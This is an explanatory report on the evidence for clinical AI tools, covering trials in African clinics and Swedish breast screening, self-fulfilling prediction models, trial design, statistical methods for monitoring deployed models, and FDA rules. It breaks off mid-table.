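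Results were better when physicians had to decide how to treat a patient, though these were also written cases. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that physicians with a chatbot made safer decisions than colleagues without one and spent more time on each case. They scored 6.5 percentage points higher, about the same as the chatbot alone.

If most of a model's advantage disappears when doctors use it, a hospital might consider leaving them out of the decision. This is already possible for some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it had 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity. But somebody still has to make sure flagged patients get treatment, and without a doctor there may be nobody to notice the system's mistakes.

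### Better notes, similar patients

Two studies tested language models in working clinics. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was the revised one. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms.

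The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, with a 95% interval from about 4 points lower to about 2 points higher.

The health workers also got no better at choosing whom to test. After the feedback, they ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and one of each was positive. The researchers' broad screening found anaemia in 11% of patients, so the workers might have found more cases by testing people with symptoms at random, although 27 tests are too few to be sure. They also cancelled 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised the worker to confirm malaria before treating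 it, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The model suggested almost four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the good advice, which weakens the case for relying on a "human in the loop" as a safeguard.

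Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients gave a much more favourable verdict. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and 16 points fewer after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients saw no significant improvement. Most of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have been right about its long-term dangers. But a hospital that relied only on reviews of written notes would have concluded that the model clearly worked.

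Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, went further and measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o, which checked each record and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher with the assistant, though this may be partly because clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes.

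Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. (Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and dying.) But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. They found no sign that the assistant harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

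The assistant may still reduce failures. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost four cents per patient to run, so if the best estimate is right, each failure avoided cost about $8 in model fees.

Clinicians' responses may have limited the benefit. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

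### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that an AI system can improve care comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI software scored each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each of the highest-scoring mammograms, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

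According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers does not by itself prove that women benefited, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years.

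Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than the standard one, and the upper limit was below that, so AI-supported reading passed. The trial did not prove that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 (interval 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more).

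These rates imply that radiologists with AI support found about 75 more cancers at screening than the standard group, but that only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of this gap. The other 64 or so extra cancers may include some caught one screening round early, which could save lives, and some that would never have harmed the women who had them. The researchers did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the number of each is not yet known. Even so, a hospital can reasonably adopt a system that finds more cancers, misses no more than before within a stated margin, causes no more false alarms and cuts the reading work by almost half.

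The result is for one version of the software, used in one way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the shares were practically the same.

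Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can check a highlighted area at a glance, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This explanation is plausible and fits the Nigerian results, but no trial has tested it directly.

### Too much trust

People can also lose accuracy by following a system too readily. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often they would be in practice.

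A system can also mislead readers when it fails to flag a cancer. In a small study of ten British readers, median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they saw the AI's output. If a model misses ten of every 100 cancers, a radiologist working alone would catch about seven of those ten, but one who sees the model's output would catch only about four. The pair would then miss about six cancers instead of three. A hospital that multiplies the separate miss rates of the model and the radiologist would therefore underestimate how many cancers they miss together. In MASAI, any such effect was evidently smaller than the benefit of using AI.

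Long use may also change how well people work without the system. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, a hospital that switches the AI off for a week to measure its benefit would overestimate that benefit, because the doctors would be doing worse than they did before the AI was introduced.

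### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can look more accurate because it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore go untreated, even though those tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

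Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 90 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The model predicts that everyone in the slow group will survive and everyone in the fast group will die.

| | Slow group alive | Fast group alive | Total alive | Predictions correct | AUC |
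|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 90 | 40 | 130 | 75% | 0.77 |
| After: only the slow group does | 90 | 20 | 110 | 85% | 0.85 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly, so the hospital withholds the treatment that works for them. Twenty more people die as a result, and every measure of the model's accuracy improves because the decision made its predictions come true.

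*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example. A hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body and uses it only for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so none of them gets the machine. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it has stopped collecting evidence on how these patients do with the machine.

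The opposite problem is that a useful model can look worse than it is. Suppose 100 patients at hospital A would develop sepsis without the alert. The alert flags 90 of them early, and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 40. Sixty patients still develop it, of whom the alert flagged 50. An audit would calculate a sensitivity of 50 out of 60, or 83%. Under the guarantee, the hospital would have to switch off an alert that had prevented 40 cases.

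Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated (its predicted risks match the observed rates) both before and after doctors start using it, then it has made no difference to outcomes. In each group of patients, either doctors treat people as they did before or the change in treatment has no effect. So stable calibration, which hospitals often treat as a sign of success, may mean that a model meant to change treatment has not affected outcomes.

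The proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the numerical example requires only a treatment that works and a model that decides who gets it. Besides accuracy, a hospital needs to track treatments and patients' outcomes and compare them with what would have happened without the model.

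### Trials that hospitals can afford

A randomised trial provides that comparison, but trials of medical AI are still rare. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites reviews that counted 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine by 2022 and 86 by 2024. Trials are rare partly because of their cost, which depends heavily on the design.

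The Nigerian study probably has the cheapest useful design. Each patient had both an unassisted and an assisted plan, so differences between patients cancelled out and a few hundred visits were enough for a fairly precise result. The study was also safe because a physician treated every patient. The design measures decisions rather than health, so it is a good way to reject a weak system before paying for a larger trial.

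To measure health, researchers usually can't randomise individual patients, because a clinician who has learned something from the system with one patient may apply it to the next. In a cluster-randomised trial, they assign whole clinicians, wards or hospitals instead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that using a prediction model is safe. Its drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each provides less new information. The number of patients has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

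$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients in each cluster and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies that $\rho$ was only 0.0056. With the same $\rho$, randomising hospitals of 2,000 patients each would have given a design effect of about 12. A trial therefore needs fewer patients if it randomises the smallest unit that keeps the two groups separate.

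Rare outcomes are the other main reason trials are expensive. The Kenyan trial had a target of 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would take about 67,000. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, but a national screening programme or a large hospital chain could.

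A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce a system. Suppose six wards start without an alert, and each month one more ward, chosen at random, switches it on. Until the last ward switches, researchers can compare wards that have the alert with wards that don't, and each ward with its own results from before the alert. The hospital would have had to install the alert ward by ward anyway, so most of the extra cost is in collecting outcomes. The analysis has to adjust for changes over time, because more wards have the alert in later months and a winter outbreak late in the trial could otherwise make it look harmful.

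Sánchez describes a trial of this kind at four stroke centres. Software detected blocked brain arteries on CT scans and alerted the team through a messaging system. Among 243 treated patients, clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner. The researchers designed the trial to measure speed, so it can't establish whether patients recovered better, but faster treatment is stronger evidence of benefit than the software's sensitivity would have been.

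In an adaptive trial, researchers change the trial as results come in, under rules they set beforehand. They might stop early if patients are clearly being harmed, or assign more patients to the option that is doing better. The rules have to account for repeated looks at the data, just as a hospital can't keep extending a test until its alert passes.

Rosenthal and colleagues want to use adaptive methods to test systems that keep changing. In what they call dynamic deployment, the trial covers the model, its users, the interface and the procedure for updating them, and researchers monitor patients' outcomes throughout. Researchers then don't have to start a new trial for each version, which matters because a model may be out of date before its results are published. However, a good result supports the updating procedure rather than any single version. A harmful update near the end could go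 unnoticed among months of good results, so researchers would have to analyse recent patients' outcomes separately. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh its benefits for surgical robots and fully autonomous systems. For those systems, a conventional trial of a fixed version still seems safer.

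## How can a guarantee be kept valid after deployment?

A guarantee applies to a system as it was during testing, but hospitals keep changing afterwards. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast-screening site that installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography machines. The AI tool that read the images had not changed, but its recall rate tripled and it flagged nearly half of all mammograms. Staff had to set a new threshold for the new images.

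At another site, the AI tool itself changed. It measured lung nodules on CT scans, and the old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of the scans that both analyzed. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

The fictional guarantee for hospital A ran from January to June and assumed that the equipment would not change. An end date helps, but a scanner upgrade in February would undermine the guarantee four months before it expired.

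### What a monitoring scheme contains

A monitoring scheme needs a metric, a tolerated limit, an alarm rule and a person with the authority to switch the system off. At hospital A, the metric is the share of septic patients whom the alert flags, and the limit is 85%. The hospital promised to switch the alert off if an audit found a lower rate. This is a poor alarm rule because chance alone can easily trigger it. Suppose the alert's true rate is 90% and each monthly audit covers 26 septic patients. Four misses would put that month's figure at 84.6%, and the alert will miss at least four about one month in four. Over six months, the chance of failing at least one audit is about 83%.

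Hospitals can easily leave it unclear who has the authority to stop a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, who wants hospitals to settle before they introduce a tool who can override it immediately, who decides whether to suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to restart. A nurse can reasonably ignore one bad alert, but probably shouldn't have to decide alone whether to turn off alerts for a whole hospital.

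Staff can also watch for problems without knowing which outputs are correct. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight published in 2026, lists signals such as clusters of overrides, requests for IT help and unusual processing times. It recommends scheduled reviews, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or software updates.

### A test that staff can check every day

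A hospital could replace the crude 85% rule with a significance test, but ordinary tests are valid for only one look at the data. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the hospital repeats it each month on new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Adding each new patient to the old data and recalculating doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary bound designed for a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded that when they recalculated it as data arrived.

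Dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the looks at the data would control false alarms. One tested scheme gives 61% of that allowance to the first look and only 0.6% to the tenth. Dividing it this way makes real problems hard to detect, and it is stricter than necessary because each look reuses most of the data from the one before.

A hospital can monitor a deployed model's error rate with a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however often anyone checks them. To build one, imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets that the error rate is above 5%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 5%. If the rate is 5% or lower, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching \$20. The hospital can therefore check the gambler's money after every patient and raise an alarm at \$20, with at most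 a 1 in 20 chance of ever raising a false alarm. The lower bound on the error rate is the lowest rate for which a gambler betting that the true rate is higher has not yet reached \$20.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the kind of error to track, a tolerated increase and a total false-alarm probability, such as 5%.
2. Use the test cases from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. This uses half of the 5%.
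3. After each new case whose right answer is known, update the lower bound on the current error rate. This uses the other half.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

Suppose the error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. The gambler's best strategy doubles the money after each error and loses about 5% of it after each correct answer. The average number of labelled cases needed to reach \$20 is roughly

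$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.1 \ln 2 + 0.9 \ln (0.90/0.95)} \approx \frac{3.00}{0.0207} \approx 145$$

So about 150 cases is the best a hospital can expect. A gambler who doesn't know that the new rate is 10% has to spread the money over many possible rates, which takes nearer 300 cases. Even this assumes that the original rate was exactly 5% and that the hospital tolerates no increase. Without those assumptions, the best case gets much worse:

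| What the hospital knows and tolerates | Rate the alarm must rule out | Labelled cases needed, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Original rate known to be exactly 5% | 5% | About 150 |
| Original rate estimated from 1,000 cases | 6.5% | About 430 |
| The same, with a tolerated increase of two points | 8.5% | About 2,700 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a related method, that larger rises take fewer cases to detect. If the original rate is exactly 5%, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 25 cases, while detecting a rise to 6% takes about 3,000.

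A long good record can also delay the alarm. If the model works well for 1,000 cases before its error rate doubles, the gambler has lost nearly everything by then and needs about 950 more cases to reach \$20. To avoid this, the hospital can start a new test with every case, each with its own gambler, and raise an alarm when any gambler reaches a set amount. There will eventually be a false alarm, but the hospital can choose how rare false alarms are. If it sets the amount at \$10,000, they will be at least 10,000 cases apart on average, and it will detect the rise to 10% after about 450 cases.

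A rise in a sepsis alert's miss rate can take months to detect. A hospital with six septic patients a week would need 25 weeks to see the 150 required to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%. By then the alert would have missed about 15 patients instead of seven or eight. The hospital could detect the same rise in the false alarm rate within four days, because it sees about 294 patients without sepsis each week, but only if it knew immediately which patients those were. Hospitals that use the same version of an alert could detect a rise in missed cases sooner by pooling their data, though a fault at only one of them would then be harder to see.

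### When the right answers arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still controls false alarms when labels arrive late, but it can't raise an alarm until they arrive. In breast screening, labels may take two years, and by then the vendor may have replaced the version of the model that missed the cancers.

For some tasks, the delay is mainly a shortage of experts to check the answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct its mistakes:

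$$\text{estimated error} = \text{error on unchecked cases by model labels} + (\text{true error} - \text{error by model labels})_{\text{checked cases}}$$

Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 6% on 1,500 unchecked cases. On 100 cases that experts have checked, its labels give 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The corrected estimate adds this 3-point gap to the 6%, giving 9%. The correction removes the bias even if the second model is poor, but a poor model does little to reduce the number of expert labels needed.

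The researchers tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at around step 760, a monitor that used only the true labels did so at around step 800, and a monitor with no true labels never did. In a second experiment, with a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at around step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at around step 530. Their method therefore needed about 30 or 40 fewer expert labels, which is a useful but modest reduction. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

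The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is funding research into cheaper labels. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports across a million exams. If the jury tends to miss the same findings as the model that wrote the reports, evaluating a million exams won't reveal the problem, so radiologists would still have to check a random sample.

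### When only flagged patients get tested

Some labels are never collected. If doctors order blood cultures only for patients the alert flags, the hospital will find almost none of the septic patients the alert misses, and the alert's measured sensitivity will be close to 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias and have studied it in diagnostic tests since at least 1983.

The remedy is to audit some of the patients who did not trigger an alert. If a hospital has 300 eligible patients and 35 alerts a week, a random tenth of the remaining patients is about 27 records, which take four and a half hours to review at ten minutes each. If the alert misses 10% of septic patients, this audit will find a missed case about every 17 weeks.

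The hospital can find more missed patients in the same hours by reviewing mostly those who scored just below the threshold. If half the missed patients are in the highest-scoring tenth of those cleared, reviewing patients from that tenth would find one about every three weeks. The hospital still needs to review a few low-scoring patients at random and give them more weight in the calculation. Otherwise it would not discover that the alert had begun to give some very sick patients low scores.

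### When the alert prevents what it predicts

An alert that leads to successful treatment can look worse than it is. In the earlier example, the alert flagged 90 of 100 future sepsis patients, but treatment prevented 40 cases and measured sensitivity fell to 83%. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that treatment can also make a model look better than it is. They consider a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, where doctors can offer follow-up appointments to those at high risk. If the appointments work, the positive predictive value (PPV) looks too low, but the negative predictive value (NPV) looks too high because the patients left without an appointment tend to be at lower risk. A real decline in the model's performance can then go unnoticed.

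The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital in the sepsis example hides one alert in ten, about nine of the 90 patients get no early warning and develop sepsis. Each of them stands for ten flagged patients, so the corrected sensitivity is

$$\frac{9 \times 10}{9 \times 10 + 10} = 90\%$$

This is the right answer, but treatment would have prevented sepsis in about four of those nine patients. Withholding the alert would be hard to justify once the hospital knows that it works. Withholding it is easier to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, or when the treatment is a follow-up appointment that doctors can still offer on their own judgement.

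A hospital can avoid withholding anything by estimating from its records how likely each patient was to be treated, then giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. This causal adjustment requires two assumptions. The first is that staff didn't act on signs of illness missing from the records, which the hospital can't verify. The second is that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. That assumption is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because staff who trust its alerts will treat almost everyone it flags. Some versions also require the hospital to spend a period after launch learning how staff respond before it can begin monitoring.

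A third approach is to compare predicted and actual risk among similar patients who received the usual care. If the model predicts a 5% risk for a group of them and 12% develop sepsis, it underestimates their risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that this comparison can remove the need to estimate how likely patients were to be treated. The approach still assumes that the records contain the reasons for treatment, and its result is harder to interpret than a PPV.

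Feng and colleagues compared these approaches in 12 simulated situations. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the measured PPV had already fallen on deployment, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Among the monitors that corrected for treatment, the one that compared predicted and actual risk was consistently the best at detecting problems. Randomising treatment helped in some situations and slowed detection in others, so a hospital should simulate its own case before asking patients to accept randomised treatment.

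### When the data change but performance doesn't

Monitoring the inputs needs no labels, but a change in the inputs may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, then blurred the images, drew zigzags on them, or moved and distorted the digits slightly. Only the last change consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten percentage points they allowed, although it looked the least serious to a person.

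Output rates can be more informative. The tripled recall rate at the breast-screening site was an obvious problem long before anyone could have known which women had cancer. However, a steady rate is weak evidence that a model still works, because the model could miss more cancers and raise more false alarms at the same time.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing first for a change in the data, then for a fall in performance, and finally for which subgroups are affected. This is a sensible way to limit how many cases experts must label. But if the first stage tests only the inputs, it will miss a change in how the same signs relate to disease, so the hospital should keep auditing a few random cases even when that test finds no change.

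### Updates that make a device worse

The obvious repair after an alarm is to retrain the model on recent patients, which may restore its performance but can also teach it something false. If the records list the 40 patients whose sepsis the alert prevented as healthy, the new model will learn that patients like them don't need an alert.

Small losses can also add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a rule that seems reasonable: approve an update if it is better than the current version on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on any other. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them. If both start at 90% and every update passes, the results are:

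| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| Update 16 | 80% | 80% |

Every update is acceptable compared with the one before, but the sixteenth version is ten points worse on both measures. Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials that allow each new drug to be slightly worse than the last. A manufacturer could cause it unintentionally, for instance by repeatedly making a device cheaper or simpler.

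Comparing every update with the original would stop this decline, but it would also let an update undo later improvements. Feng and colleagues therefore require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they limit the expected number of bad approvals over a set period. Update 2 would fail because it is worse than the original on both measures. In their simulations, the stricter rules controlled bio-creep and still approved most good updates. However, they can be slower, and when proposed updates alternately improved and declined, comparing each update only with the latest version gave the best average performance.

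These safeguards assume that the patient population stays much the same, but models are often updated because the data have shifted. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that still work under such shifts.

### Changes agreed in advance

Manufacturers used to need a separate FDA review for each significant change to an AI device. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for a set of future changes when they apply to sell the device. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) summarises the agency's final guidance, issued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

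- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each one, including how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain the model
- an assessment of how the changes could affect safety and effectiveness

The maker of a sepsis alert might submit a plan to the FDA to retrain the model once a year on the same inputs. Its protocol might require 2,000 new cases from five hospitals and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity. If the FDA authorises the plan and a retrained model passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If the model fails, the old version stays in use. Extending the alert to children would be outside the plan and need a separate review.

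An update plan that compares each new version only with the latest one would permit bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. Requiring a fixed minimum performance or comparing each new version with all earlier ones would limit this decline. An authorised update doesn't renew a hospital's own guarantee, because the hospital tested a different version.

The hospital could check the new version with little staff time by running it silently beside the old one. If the two disagree on 60 of 3,000 patients, staff need to review only those 60 records to find out which version makes fewer mistakes, because any mistakes on the other patients are shared. At ten minutes per record, this takes ten hours. The review would show whether the update was an improvement at that hospital, but not the new version's total error rate.

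### What hospitals do

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, published in March 2026, sets out four steps for British departments: list their AI tools, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. Since October 2024, UK rules have required an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, and the inventory must include the version in use. The college also wants each department to name someone to be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

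It recommends monitoring how staff use a tool and how it fits into their work, as well as how accurate it is. In an illustrative case, a child with a bleed in the brain waits hours for a diagnosis because the hospital's triage tool works only on adults. The radiographer notices the bleed but assumes the software will move the scan up the queue. An audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would not have found this problem. The department fixes it by sending every child's head scan to the top of the list.

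The guidance leaves sample sizes and alarm limits to each department. For example, it suggests a closer review if disagreement between the AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. If each audit covers 100 cases, that is a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance. With 500 cases in each, the same percentage rise is almost certainly not chance. Disagreement will also fall if radiologists start to defer to the software, even though the two will make more mistakes together. Schabacker has a similar worry about human review and wants hospitals to audit whether reviewers catch serious errors.

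In the United States, Schabacker announced in November 2026 that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of participants. ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December. It had already expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise, but calculating an error rate also requires counting how often hospitals use the device.

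Many tools probably get little systematic monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing checks as often manual and sporadic. Some hospitals may monitor tools that came without a plan, but others may not know which tools they have. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Imprivata, in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations at least sometimes deployed AI without formal approval from their IT department. Imprivata has an interest in finding such problems, but a hospital can't make someone responsible for switching off a tool it has no record of.

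## What must be shown before medical AI may be used?

An American hospital can use an AI tool without anyone having shown a regulator how well it works on that hospital's patients. Device law governs whether a manufacturer may sell a product for a stated purpose anywhere in the country. The fictional guarantee for hospital A is narrower and covers how often an alert will catch sepsis on particular wards. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are moving towards assessing local performance, mostly through checks after sale, but none yet requires a numerical bound for each hospital.

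### Which software counts as a device

The FDA regulates software only if it is a medical device, which broadly means that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that definition. To qualify for the exemption, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
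- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its advice and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads head scans fails the first condition, and a symptom checker for the public fails the third. A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor and shows the guideline behind each suggestion may meet all four. The last condition is hard for machine learning to meet. A doctor can check a warning about a recorded allergy, but has little way to check a sepsis score of 37 that a large set of decision trees calculated from the patient's chart.

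The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. The agency considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

This boundary may matter more than any rule about testing, because a company with exempt software doesn't have to give the FDA any evidence. Epic, for example, released its original sepsis model without FDA clearance. The exemption is also based on the assumption that professionals who can review advice will reject bad advice. The health workers in the Nigerian study were only slightly better than chance at doing this, though doctors might do better.

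### Equivalent to an earlier device

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). A Class III device generally needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. More than 96% of AI devices took this route, according to American Hospital Association comments summarised by the trade magazine 24x7.

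Comparing a device with its predicate sets no fixed minimum for performance. If reviewers accept devices that are slightly worse than their predicates, the bio-creep that can affect one product's software updates could also occur across several companies' products. Such a decline has not been documented, and the FDA can demand more data and sets special requirements for some types of device.

Clearance covers the parts of a performance guarantee unevenly:

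| Part of a guarantee | What 510(k) clearance usually supplies |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Measures that the manufacturer proposes, such as sensitivity and specificity |
| Context of use | An intended use for the whole country, with no particular hospital, staff or workflow |
| Bound | Performance comparable to the predicate's |
| Confidence level | Whatever the manufacturer's study can support |
| Assumptions | Instructions about suitable patients and equipment |
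| Consequence of a breach | Duties to report serious harm and correct faults, but no automatic withdrawal |

In January 2025 the agency issued a draft guidance on AI devices that would fill some of these gaps. As part of what it calls a "total product life cycle" approach, the FDA (2025) recommends that manufacturers explain how they gathered their data, how well the device works in important subgroups and how they plan to monitor it after sale, but these recommendations are not binding. Neither Arnold & Porter nor Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary of FDA policy, mentions a final version, so the guidance was probably still a draft in late summer 2026.

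### Three devices out of 1,357

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, counted over 1,250 authorised AI devices by July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024. Lunde and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence for such devices in *PLOS Digital Health*. They used the FDA's database and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology to list all 1,357 AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They then searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, for studies linked to each device.

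| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
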